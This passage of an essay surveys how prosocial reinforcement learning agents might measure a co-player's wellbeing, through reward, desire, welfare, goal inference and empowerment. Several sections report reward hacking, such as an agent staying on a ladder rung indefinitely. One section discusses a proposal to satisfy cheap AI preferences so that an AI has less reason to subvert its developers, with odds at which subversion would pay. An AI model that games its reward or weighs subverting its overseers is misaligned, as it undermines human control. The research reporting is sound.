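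A prosocial agent could use the reward function from the character's training, if it had access to that function, but the function may depend on information that only the training environment provided. For example, a coding model may have earned its reward by passing tests, and most users who ask for a program don't supply any. A reward model can score any answer, but its scores reflect the preferences of the people who rated answers during training, and the current user may want something different.

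The prosocial agent's designers could also write a new function, whose output would be based on their opinion of how the co-player is doing. That opinion might be a better measure than the original reward function, but the co-player's training would no longer be evidence for it.

### A helper and a follower

An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice of function. Suppose a helper meets the agent that learned to follow its partner and kept following an anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next. The helper can leave the agent alone, block it from reaching any spheres, or lead it to the spheres in the correct order. Each time the agent follows a leader to a sphere counts as one step spent following.

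| Helper's choice | Cost to helper | Follower's reward | Steps spent following | Reward minus cost | Steps minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | −6 | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| Block its way | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Lead it correctly | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

A helper that counts the follower's reward will lead it, but one that counts the steps the follower spends following will leave it with the anti-expert. The follower will follow the anti-expert for as many steps as it would follow the helper, and the helper gives up nothing.

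Changing the weights doesn't make the two helpers equivalent. If the first helper multiplies the follower's reward by a weight w before subtracting its own cost, it leaves the follower alone when w is below 1/6, blocks it when w is between 1/6 and 1/2, and leads it when w is above 1/2. The second helper leaves the follower alone for any positive weight it gives to following.

Which helper is better for the follower depends on how one describes the follower's goal. Its goal may be simply to follow, in which case leaving it alone is fine. Or it may be trying to reach the right spheres and mistakenly believe that its partner knows the way. If so, the reward is the better measure, and only leading it helps it succeed. Its behaviour with the anti-expert fits both descriptions. Researchers could gather more evidence by giving it two partners, one that had led it to rewards and one to penalties,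 and seeing which it followed.

### Means that count as ends

A co-player that faithfully pursues its reward may still be rewarded for things that nobody wants for their own sake. Shaping bonuses, for instance, reward progress as well as success. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies reward functions that mix terminal goals, which people value for themselves, with instrumental goals, which people value for what they lead to.

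They define the mixture using the value V of a situation, which is how much reward an agent that acts optimally can expect from there on, relative to the long-run average. A reward function mixes means with ends to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β) · r + β · V

where r is the reward that expresses the terminal goals. At β = 1, the function rewards a situation purely for its prospects.

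Their main example shows how bad the results of a small mixture can be. An agent waits for a long time in a common state, passes through an instrumental state where the reward is −1, reaches a valuable goal and starts again. It can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely. If a full cycle takes 100 steps on average and the goal is worth 100, completing cycles earns 99 per cycle, or 0.99 per step.

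If the designers give the instrumental state a reward of 5 instead of −1, completing cycles earns 105 per cycle, or 1.05 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward will stay there forever. It earns −1 per step when judged by the terminal goals, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to this result in their example if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough.

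The problem can also arise when a program learns the reward function from people. In a common method, people choose between short clips of behaviour. They consider where each clip is heading as well as what happens in it, but the method assumes they judge only what happens. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people choose this way between clips of a single move, then with enough data the program learns V plus a constant, and so treats value as if it were reward.

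They also describe an agent that played the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key. The learned function rewarded the agent for climbing the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A prosocial agent that counted this reward would help the game-playing agent stay there.

A milder version could occur in Clean Up. Suppose a co-player gets a reward of 1 per apple, and designers encourage it to clean by adding 0.1 each time it removes waste. A prosocial agent can help it collect 10 apples and clean 20 times, for a total of 12, or collect 8 apples and clean 50 times, for a total of 13. The agent chooses the second option, which yields fewer apples, although the designers only wanted the water clean so that apples would grow. They could avoid this by using a potential-based bonus.

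An agent can still come to value for its own sake something its designer intended only as a means. Marklund and colleagues mention an evolutionary explanation of why people seem to have built-in desires for food and play, although these only indirectly serve reproduction. Someone who plays for fun is not mistaken about what play is for. Similarly, the Montezuma player may have learned to pursue the top rung itself. If so, the learned reward is a good measure of the player's own goal, even though it measures the designers' goal badly.

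### Reward as a measure of pleasure

So far, "how the co-player is doing" has meant its progress towards somebody's goal. Mohamed and colleagues describe reward as a signal of how good an experience was, which suggests the stronger claim that reward measures the co-player's welfare. A co-player is a subject of welfare if things can go well or badly for it. Whether it is one is a separate question from what would be good for it if it were.

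According to hedonism, welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. Tomasik argues that even simple reinforcement learning agents deserve a very small amount of moral concern, because sentience comes in degrees and these agents share some of the processes by which animals evaluate what happens to them. He suggests that a fruit fly might matter thousands of times more than such an agent per learning update, though he admits he made this number up.

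Tomasik thinks pleasure is more likely to correspond to reward than to the learning signal. Neuroscientists distinguish liking something from wanting it and from learning about it. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts a reward, its dopamine neurons respond to the cue rather than the reward, but the main pleasure comes from consuming the reward. Tomasik therefore associates reward with liking, and the difference between reward and prediction with learning.

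Tomasik doesn't think the sign of the reward shows whether an agent is suffering. One program that learns to balance a pole gets a reward of 0 until the pole falls and −1 when it does. If the designers add a large constant to every reward, all the rewards become positive, but in an episode of fixed length, the same actions remain best. He finds it absurd that this change could turn suffering into happiness.

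The missing zero point matters when a prosocial agent can decide how long an episode lasts. Suppose a co-player gets −0.1 at every step and only the prosocial agent can end the episode. Ten more steps would count as −1, so the prosocial agent has a reason to stop. If the designers had added 0.2 to every reward, the co-player's best actions would be the same, but ten more steps would count as +1 and the prosocial agent would have a reason to continue.

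Tomasik considers placing the zero point between experiences an agent seeks and ones it tries to escape and avoid in future. He finds this more plausible than using the reward's sign, but it doesn't settle every case. For example, the pole-balancing program could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also treat reward as the counterpart of pleasure but deny that it measures happiness. They define an agent's happiness at a step as

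r + γV̂(after) − V̂(before)

where V̂ is the agent's own prediction of its future return. Many algorithms use this same quantity to train the critic. An agent is happy when things turn out better than it predicted, including its prospects. In one of their examples, an airline passenger gets a free drink just before hearing that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but the news about her future makes her unhappy overall.

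Suppose a co-player eats an apple worth 1 at the end of an episode. If its critic had predicted a return of 0.8, its happiness is 0.2. If the critic had predicted 1.2, its happiness is −0.2, even though the reward is the same.

The definition partly solves the zero-point problem, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change whether an agent is happy once it has adjusted its predictions. But Daswani and Leike proved that an agent that knows its environment perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however much reward it gets. A prosocial agent that counted happiness in this sense would therefore gain nothing on average from keeping a well-informed co-player supplied with apples. It would do better to surprise co-players that expected little reward. Daswani and Leike note that an agent whose predictions were fixed low enough would be happy at every step but wouldn't act sensibly.

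The definition also depends on the critic, which may not match the policy. When the CoinRun agent ran through the end wall, it got no reward and its critic's prediction fell, so its happiness was negative by this definition.

Data from people don't settle whether happiness follows reward or surprise. Daswani and Leike used data from an experiment in which about 18,000 people played a smartphone game, choosing between certain and risky rewards and reporting how happy they were. Predictions from their surprise-based definition of happiness had an average correlation of 0.56 with the reports, compared with 0.59 for predictions based on reward alone. They consider this inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, which makes the two measures hard to tell apart.

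The happiness of different agents is hard to compare because the size of the measure depends on the scale of the rewards, so only its sign is informative. Agent A could instead use its own predictions to evaluate what happens to agent B, much as people imagine themselves in someone else's position. Two agents with different expectations might then each conclude that the other is happier.

### Reward as a measure of desire

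On desire theories, someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they desire. Applying these theories to a trained agent requires a theory of what desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held kind of theory is that a desire is a disposition to act to bring something about. This kind of theory supports counting the co-player's learned goal rather than its reward.

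The philosopher Timothy Schroeder makes the strongest argument for connecting desire with reward. On his theory, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. A review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out an argument for this theory that starts from the claim that reinforcement learning theory reveals what a reward is. In the ordinary sense, getting a reward means being given something one desires. If both senses of "reward" refer to the same thing, reinforcement learning theory also reveals what desire is.

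Schroeder uses evidence from neuroscience to argue that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is a common cause of the actions, pleasures and some of the patterns of attention that people associate with desire. The system produces a form of unconscious learning, so he identifies desire with that learning mechanism and treats the actions, pleasures and attention as its usual effects.

*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) explains the version of the reward theory that Schroeder developed with Nomy Arpaly. In their example, an inexperienced dancer called Juan takes a matching step backward and his partner smiles. On their theory, if the smile triggers a learning signal in his brain, Juan desires the smile or something it signifies, such as her approval.

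Pober also describes Radioman, an imaginary person devised by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. He doesn't seem to desire that the radios be on, so a disposition to act may not be enough for desire. The eastbound co-player looks rather like Radioman. It keeps going east, but apples drove its learning, which on Schroeder's theory is a reason to count its apples and ignore its steps.

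As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theory implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn from them in the right way. Many people find this hard to accept.

Trained agents raise a further difficulty for Schroeder's theory, which requires the agent's own representations to drive its learning. In Clean Up, the game detects that a player has eaten an apple, and the player's network need not represent apples at all. Tomasik notes that it isn't always clear which parts of a program are the agent and which are its environment, so one could treat the reward function and learning algorithm as parts of the agent. The whole training system might then desire apples. But once developers freeze the network and stop computing rewards, nothing turns an apple into a learning signal. The theory therefore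 gives some support to counting a co-player's reward during training and very little afterwards.

Pober identifies desire with the reward the system expects rather than the reward it receives. The difference matters for addiction, in which the brain overestimates how rewarding a drug will be. Arpaly and Schroeder regard this overestimate as a false prediction that leaves the person's desires unchanged, but on Pober's theory it changes what the person desires.

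These are theories about brains, but they can be extended to the CoinRun agent, whose policy, critic and reward function favoured three different things.

| Theory | What the CoinRun agent would desire |
|---|---|
| Desire as a disposition to act | Going right |
| Schroeder's theory, based on received reward | Getting the coin, if the reward function is part of the agent |
| Pober's theory, based on expected reward | Reaching the end wall |

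A prosocial agent that wanted to satisfy the CoinRun agent's desires would have to choose between these theories, and it would count the reward only if it chose Schroeder's.

Reinforcement learning may still be important for whether something has goals at all. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that systems trained this way are agents because their training is sensitive to the instrumental value of their outputs, meaning that they learn to choose outputs for their effect on what the systems encounter next. On this view, supervised learning, which uses examples of correct outputs, does not produce agents. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can, in a sense, act for reasons. These arguments support attributing goals to a co-player, but they don't show that its goal is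 reward.

On objective list theories, things such as knowledge and achievement are good for someone whether or not they want them. In people, reward may go along with some of these goods. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* cites research suggesting that progress in learning is itself rewarding, so a human life with a lot of reward would involve gaining knowledge and developing abilities. An agent might need some skill to get a high return in Clean Up, but it could also get one because another player did all the cleaning.

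### Whether the co-player has welfare at all

Even a correct theory of what is good for welfare subjects would not show that a co-player is a welfare subject. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing AI systems are welfare subjects. Their main example is the language agent, a language model inside a larger program that stores its observations, goals and plans as text. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their answers in its plans.

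Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent has beliefs and desires on almost all the theories they consider, including ones that don't require consciousness. On some of these theories, a simple reinforcement learning agent also has beliefs and desires if it responds to changes in its environment in ways that promote its goals. Under their Simple Connection principle, something is a subject of welfare if and only if it can possess at least one welfare good. So if a satisfied desire is a welfare good, anything that can have its desires satisfied is a subject of welfare.

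Combined with a simple action-based theory of desire, the principle would imply that the eastbound co-player is a subject of welfare and that each step east benefits it slightly. That is hard to believe of a small network that only moves east, which is a reason to doubt either the principle or the theory of desire.

The philosopher Walter Veit rejects the principle. He points out in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that a plant can be healthy and someone can love an orchid, but neither gives the plant welfare. In his view, only sentient beings, those that can have experiences that feel good or bad, can have welfare, and goods such as knowledge and satisfied desires matter only when they belong to such a being.

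Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that sentience isn't what makes satisfied desires benefit a being. They imagine a being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences, and then give it a constant mild feeling of pleasure. They find it odd that this unchanging feeling could make the being start to benefit from satisfying its desires. Veit replies that the pleasure in this example is unrelated to the being's desires. He thinks people would judge that the being had benefited if it felt satisfaction when it got what it wanted.

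Veit's change to the example makes sentience look more relevant but doesn't prove that it is necessary, since someone could hold that the satisfied desire and the feeling are separate benefits. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* argues instead that the leading versions of hedonism, desire theory and objective list theory don't imply that current AI systems have welfare.

This dispute doesn't decide whether a prosocial agent should count reward. If Veit is right and a co-player feels nothing, neither apples nor steps east are good for it, although its reward could still accurately measure what it pursues. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are right and desire is what matters, the co-player could benefit, but only from getting what it desires, which may not be what its designers rewarded. Researchers who study welfare in language models can also test preferences directly. *Probing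 the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) does this with verbal and behavioural tests, on the assumption that satisfying an AI's preferences is closely connected with its welfare.

### Giving an AI the reward it wants

If an AI turns out to want reward, developers could give it some. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. It compares such preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can lead people to steal if they have no other way to eat.

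The most notable candidate is a preference for reward. Suppose an AI wants its developers to compute an update to its network using a reward of 1, and doesn't care whether anyone uses the updated network. The developers could compute this update after each task and leave the deployed model unchanged. Deployment wouldn't otherwise involve a reward, so the developers would be supplying one only because the AI wanted it.

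To find out how much payment is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with a neutral outcome if it loses. They would adjust the payment until the AI was indifferent. An AI with only cheap preferences would then have a reason to subvert its developers only if it thought its chance of success was higher than 0.99 times its confidence that they would pay, which is about 79% if it is 80% confident. Developers don't need to compare the AI's preferences with anyone else's, because they only have to know what the AI would accept.

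The proposal has several weaknesses. The AI might not believe the offer, or might put less effort into its work once it was sure of getting what it was promised. Any more ambitious goals it had might influence its behaviour more once its easily satisfied preferences were met. When the proposer tried a version of the offer on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences, though in one sample it chose a donation to charity.

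Redwood Research supports the idea mainly because it could make AIs safer and more useful. An AI that can get what it wants by cooperating has less to gain from taking control, and an AI that isn't preoccupied with its score may do better work on tasks that are hard to check. The proposal also mentions possible moral obligations to AIs, but the safety and usefulness reasons would apply even to an AI that had no welfare.

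Developers who followed this proposal would compensate an AI with reward only if they had evidence that the AI wanted it. The usual formulas for prosocial agents include every co-player's reward without such evidence. If an AI had a different, easily satisfied preference, the developers would satisfy that instead. For the eastbound co-player, this might mean providing a clear path east.

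## Prosocial agents that do not read the co-player's reward

Every formula described so far takes the co-player's reward as an input. A simulation can easily supply it, but car manufacturers, for example, have no reason to make their cars report their objectives to other manufacturers' cars. Some researchers have therefore built prosocial agents that rely on the co-player's behavior instead. Such an agent's objective no longer includes the reward that the co-player's designers specified, but what replaces it isn't necessarily closer to what the co-player pursues.

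### Estimating a co-player's reward from one's own

In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues proposed a method based on how people imagine themselves in someone else's place. During training, each agent receives every agent's observations and actions, but only its own reward. It learns a model f that predicts its own reward at each step, then applies the model to the steps of other agents:

r̂ᵢⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, o′ⱼ)

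where oⱼ is what agent j observed, aⱼ is what it did and o′ⱼ is what it observed next. The result estimates what agent i would have earned in j's place. Each observation is centred on its own agent, so eating an apple looks much the same from every agent's position. An agent also keeps retraining its model on up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps. Otherwise, one that had spent a long time cleaning might no longer recognize that another agent had eaten an apple.

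The estimates can enter learning in two places, one of which is the reward. In this version, the agent keeps a running total of each co-player's estimated rewards, with older rewards counting less. It puts the totals into one of the usual formulas and adds the result to its own reward. The agent can also look ahead by applying its own critic to the co-player's latest observation and crediting the co-player with the predicted return. This helps with cleaners, who have earned little so far but will soon have apples to eat.

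The other version leaves the reward and the critic alone and changes how strongly training reinforces each action. For each step of co-player j, agent i computes

δᵢⱼ = r̂ᵢⱼ + γVᵢ(o′ⱼ) − Vᵢ(oⱼ)

where V is the prediction of i's critic. The score is positive if the step went better for j than i's critic expected. Training then gives more credit to those of i's actions that such steps tend to follow.

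### Results in three games

Mohamed and colleagues tested both versions in three games, with five agents in Clean Up and Escape Room and seven in Commons Harvest. In Escape Room, a door opens if at least three agents pull a lever at the same time. Each agent that pulls gets a reward of −1, and each agent at the open door receives 10, so the best possible total is 17. In Commons Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. Mohamed and colleagues chose the settings for each kind of agent on three random seeds, then trained new agents on eight different seeds.

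The table gives the group's average combined return, with the return of its poorest agent in brackets.

| What the agents count | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own reward | −0.3 (−0.3) | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| True rewards, added to their own | 17.0 (−1) | 1,530 (0) | 657 (0.6) |
| Estimated rewards, added in the policy update | 15.7 (−1) | 1,286 (83) | 416 (8.5) |
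| True rewards, with inequity aversion | 17.0 (−1) | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Estimated rewards, with inequity aversion and look-ahead | 17.0 (−1) | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0.3) |

Agents that estimated rewards did about as well in Escape Room and Clean Up as agents that read them. They did worse in Commons Harvest, though they still collected twice as much as selfish agents. The reward model there had to use image features learned for choosing actions, and the penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominated what it learned. The agents that added true rewards collected more, but a single agent collected about 560 of their 657 points.

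In Clean Up, the group that added true rewards earned a reward of 1,530, but its poorest agent got nothing. Its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. The inequity-averse group with estimated rewards earned about 12% less but divided the reward almost equally.

The two groups in this contrast also had different preferences, so it doesn't show that agents become fairer when they can't see one another's rewards. When agents added estimated rewards to their own reward, they earned 1,512 and their poorest agent also got nothing. The better comparison is between the two inequity-averse groups, where the group that used estimated rewards did better on both measures. But only that group had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled its return and may explain its lead.

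The look-ahead failed when each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window around itself. The inequity-averse agents then earned nothing in Clean Up, although their reward estimates were as accurate as before. Agents with true rewards and the look-ahead also earned nothing, so the critic caused the failure, because it had to evaluate positions from views unlike its own. Agents that used the estimates in the policy update still earned about 1,280.

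In Escape Room, the same three agents pulled the lever at a loss in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues got agents to share the loss by having each one track everyone's estimated returns and give less weight to its own gains when it had been ahead. The agent with the lowest return then gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1, but the group's total fell from 17 to about 13. The agents did not coordinate who pulled the lever. Each pulled it on the first step with a probability of 0.35, so exactly three did so only 18% of the time.

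### When an apple is worth 2 to some agents

Mohamed and colleagues also ran Clean Up with two of the five agents earning 2 per apple instead of 1. An agent that estimates others' rewards using its own reward function can't detect this difference, but the poorest agent again earned more in groups using estimated rewards than in groups with the same preference using true rewards. With inequity aversion, for example, the poorest agent earned 224 instead of 117.

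No group divided the apples by value, whether it used true or estimated rewards. The two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others, so they got about twice the return. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore can't show whether estimating rewards misleads agents that would otherwise account for such differences.

It is also unclear whether the high-value agents should have had more apples. The 2 may reflect only a designer's choice of scale, and if so, ignoring it would be reasonable.

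### What the estimate leaves out

The method replaces the reward that the co-player's designers assigned to an event with the reward that the agent's own designers would have assigned to it. If all agents have the same reward function, the two numbers are nearly equal, and the estimate has the same faults as the reward. For example, when the eastbound co-player walks over a stray apple, an observer that has learned the value of apples credits the co-player with a reward of 1, just as the game does. The look-ahead can make the estimate worse. If the co-player is standing in a full orchard, the observer's critic predicts a high return because the observer would eat the apples, although the co-player will walk past them.

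If the agents' rewards come from different events, the estimate may leave out all of the co-player's reward. For example, an observer that has only received reward from apples would estimate zero reward for a co-player whose designers reward it for cleaning.

Kong and colleagues also have an agent judge co-players by its own reward, but it rewards them for helping. At each step, the agent gives away a share of its reward based on the measure of friendliness described earlier. With one co-player, the share is

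w = (Q(actual action) − expected Q) / (highest Q − lowest Q)

where Q is the return the agent predicts for itself after each of the co-player's possible actions. Suppose Q is 10 if the co-player helps and 4 if it doesn't. If the agent thought help was 25% likely, it expected 5.5 and gives away 75% of its reward. If it thought help was 90% likely, it gives away only 10%. A co-player that does worse than expected gets nothing.

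These gifts protect the agent from exploitation, but the formula doesn't measure how the co-player is doing. A co-player that is in trouble and can't help the agent gets no gift, and one that does help gets reward whether or not it pursues reward.

### Inferring the co-player's goal

A more direct approach is to infer the co-player's goal from its actions. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) gave each agent a goal that the other couldn't see. Each agent's network takes in the situation, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other's goal. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other's position and adjusts the guessed goal to make the other's last action more likely.

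In one game, two agents collect coins of three colours, and each has one colour as its goal. Both agents receive the same reward:

R = (coins of one agent's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

Agents that inferred goals collected more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Other agents collected about as many of one as of the other, even when they could predict their partner's next move about half the time. Across three games, the inference method settled on the correct goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

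Inferring another agent's goal doesn't make an agent prosocial. In another game, two agents competed for ingredients and only one could finish its recipe. Agents that inferred their rival's goal won about 75–80% of games against agents that didn't. In the coin game, agents helped each other because the designers' formula rewarded both agents for coins of either agent's colour, so an agent could use the inferred goal to earn that reward.

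The inferring agents also had an easy version of the problem, because every goal came from a short list, the other agent had trained on the same games, and the designers had supplied the goal as an input. If the list contained only colours, an agent watching the eastbound co-player would have to infer that its goal was whichever colour lay to the east. The limits on inferring goals from behaviour discussed earlier apply to any longer list.

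A mistaken co-player is a particular problem for this method because it assumes that the other agent acts as the observer would. If a competent observer watched the agent that followed an anti-expert to the wrong spheres, it would infer that those spheres were the agent's goal, because the observer would touch them only if they were its own goal. It might then lead the agent to more penalties.

If the co-player's goal is harmful, such as hitting other players with the beam, an agent that values the co-player's success would help it find targets. But the agent would have an explicit guess at the goal, so its designers could tell it not to help with such goals. This safeguard fails if the harmful goal isn't on the list and the agent mistakes it for a harmless one.

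### Preserving the co-player's choices

An agent can also help without knowing the goal at all. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to maximize the choice available to another agent, called the leader. They reason that being able to reach many situations is useful for most goals. They measure choice in three ways:

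- the number of states the leader might be in after n steps
- the entropy of those states, −Σ p log p, which is highest when many states are about equally likely
- the entropy of the leader's next action, which is much easier to compute.

In a grid game where a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch, helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, and the leader reached its apple. In a foraging game that needed two agents to collect each apple, a helper trained to increase the leader's choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, pursuers caught the leader less often when its helpers were trained on choice rather than on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that choice worked better in tag because it gives feedback at every step, whereas the reward mostly changes when a pursuer catches the leader.

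In another grid game, the leader's apple was in a dead end. An agent in a dead end has few places to go, so a helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance to keep the leader's options open, which kept the leader from the apple. A longer horizon fixed this case, but Franzmeyer and colleagues say their method isn't guaranteed to serve the leader's reward.

Entropy can also be low because a co-player strongly prefers one move, even when nothing blocks the others. If the co-player is equally likely to take any of four moves, the entropy of its next action is 2 bits. If it goes east 97% of the time and takes each other move 1% of the time, the entropy is 0.24 bits. A helper that maximized this measure would have a reason to move the eastbound co-player to a place where it didn't know what to do.

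Choice preservation is better suited than goal inference to a co-player that is mistaken but might change its mind, because it doesn't commit the helper to the mistake. It does less for the agent that follows the anti-expert, because that agent could already reach the right spheres and needed someone to lead it there. It also offers no protection against a harmful goal. The helpers in the game of tag would have had the same reason to keep the leader's escape routes open if the leader had been fleeing after attacking someone. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the generally useful aims behind their argument, such as acquiring resources, can have harmful effects.

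### Control over what happens next

A related measure is empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. *AvE* (2020) describes a helper that increases a person's empowerment instead of inferring their goal. Formally, if A is the person's action and S′ the later state, empowerment uses the mutual information

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

where H is entropy. If four equally likely moves lead to four different squares, this is 2 bits. If boxes block all four moves, it is 0. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that the AvE method was sensitive to how far it looked ahead. Of the horizons from 1 to 12 steps, only 2 led the helper both to open the door and to keep out of the leader's way in the dead-end game.

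The original definition of empowerment assumes that actions are chosen in whichever way gives the most control. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) instead uses the person's current behaviour, so that the assistant helps them reach the states they seem to want rather than every possible state. This brings the measure closer to a learned goal, but it can't be used for a fully predictable co-player. If the co-player always goes east, its action carries no information, so the measure is 0 whatever the helper does.

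Helping one agent can also harm another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in 400 small grid worlds that contained a bystander. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less control than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant increases the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
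|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under this definition, any loss of control counts, so an assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders might score about 50%. The 96% is much harder to explain that way. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant assumed the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it already allowed for those movements.

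Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grid worlds where the bystander had lost control, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. Yang and colleagues weighted the two agents equally and note that there is no established way to choose the weights. Measuring both agents' control in bits avoids the arbitrary scale of rewards, but it doesn't determine how much of one agent's control is worth giving up for another's.

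### Finishing what a person would predictably do

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a person types. Their assistant learns to write only the predictable part of a program and leave the decisions to the person. A language model estimates the probability of the text that follows a given point in an example program, and the assistant trains on the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. The threshold was 1 in 16 for the version that people tried.

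Eighteen programmers used both this new assistant and a standard one that made suggestions of up to 20 tokens, and 78% said they would enjoy using the new one more. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the standard assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Ellis and colleagues tested the new assistant only on competition-style programming problems.

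The training rewards predictable code, whatever its purpose. If a programmer is about to make a common mistake, that mistake may be the most predictable continuation, and Ellis and colleagues didn't remove incorrect solutions from the training examples. The assistant would also write the routine parts of a harmful program. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) raises a similar concern about using empowerment to measure AI agents' capabilities, because a measure that ignores goals could also help make agents more effective in harmful settings.

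An assistant of this kind would treat the eastbound co-player very differently from how a helper would if it tried to make the co-player's next action less certain. Every step east is predictable, so the assistant would take those steps for the co-player, which is close to serving the co-player's learned goal. It would likewise take the agent that follows the anti-expert to the next wrong sphere.
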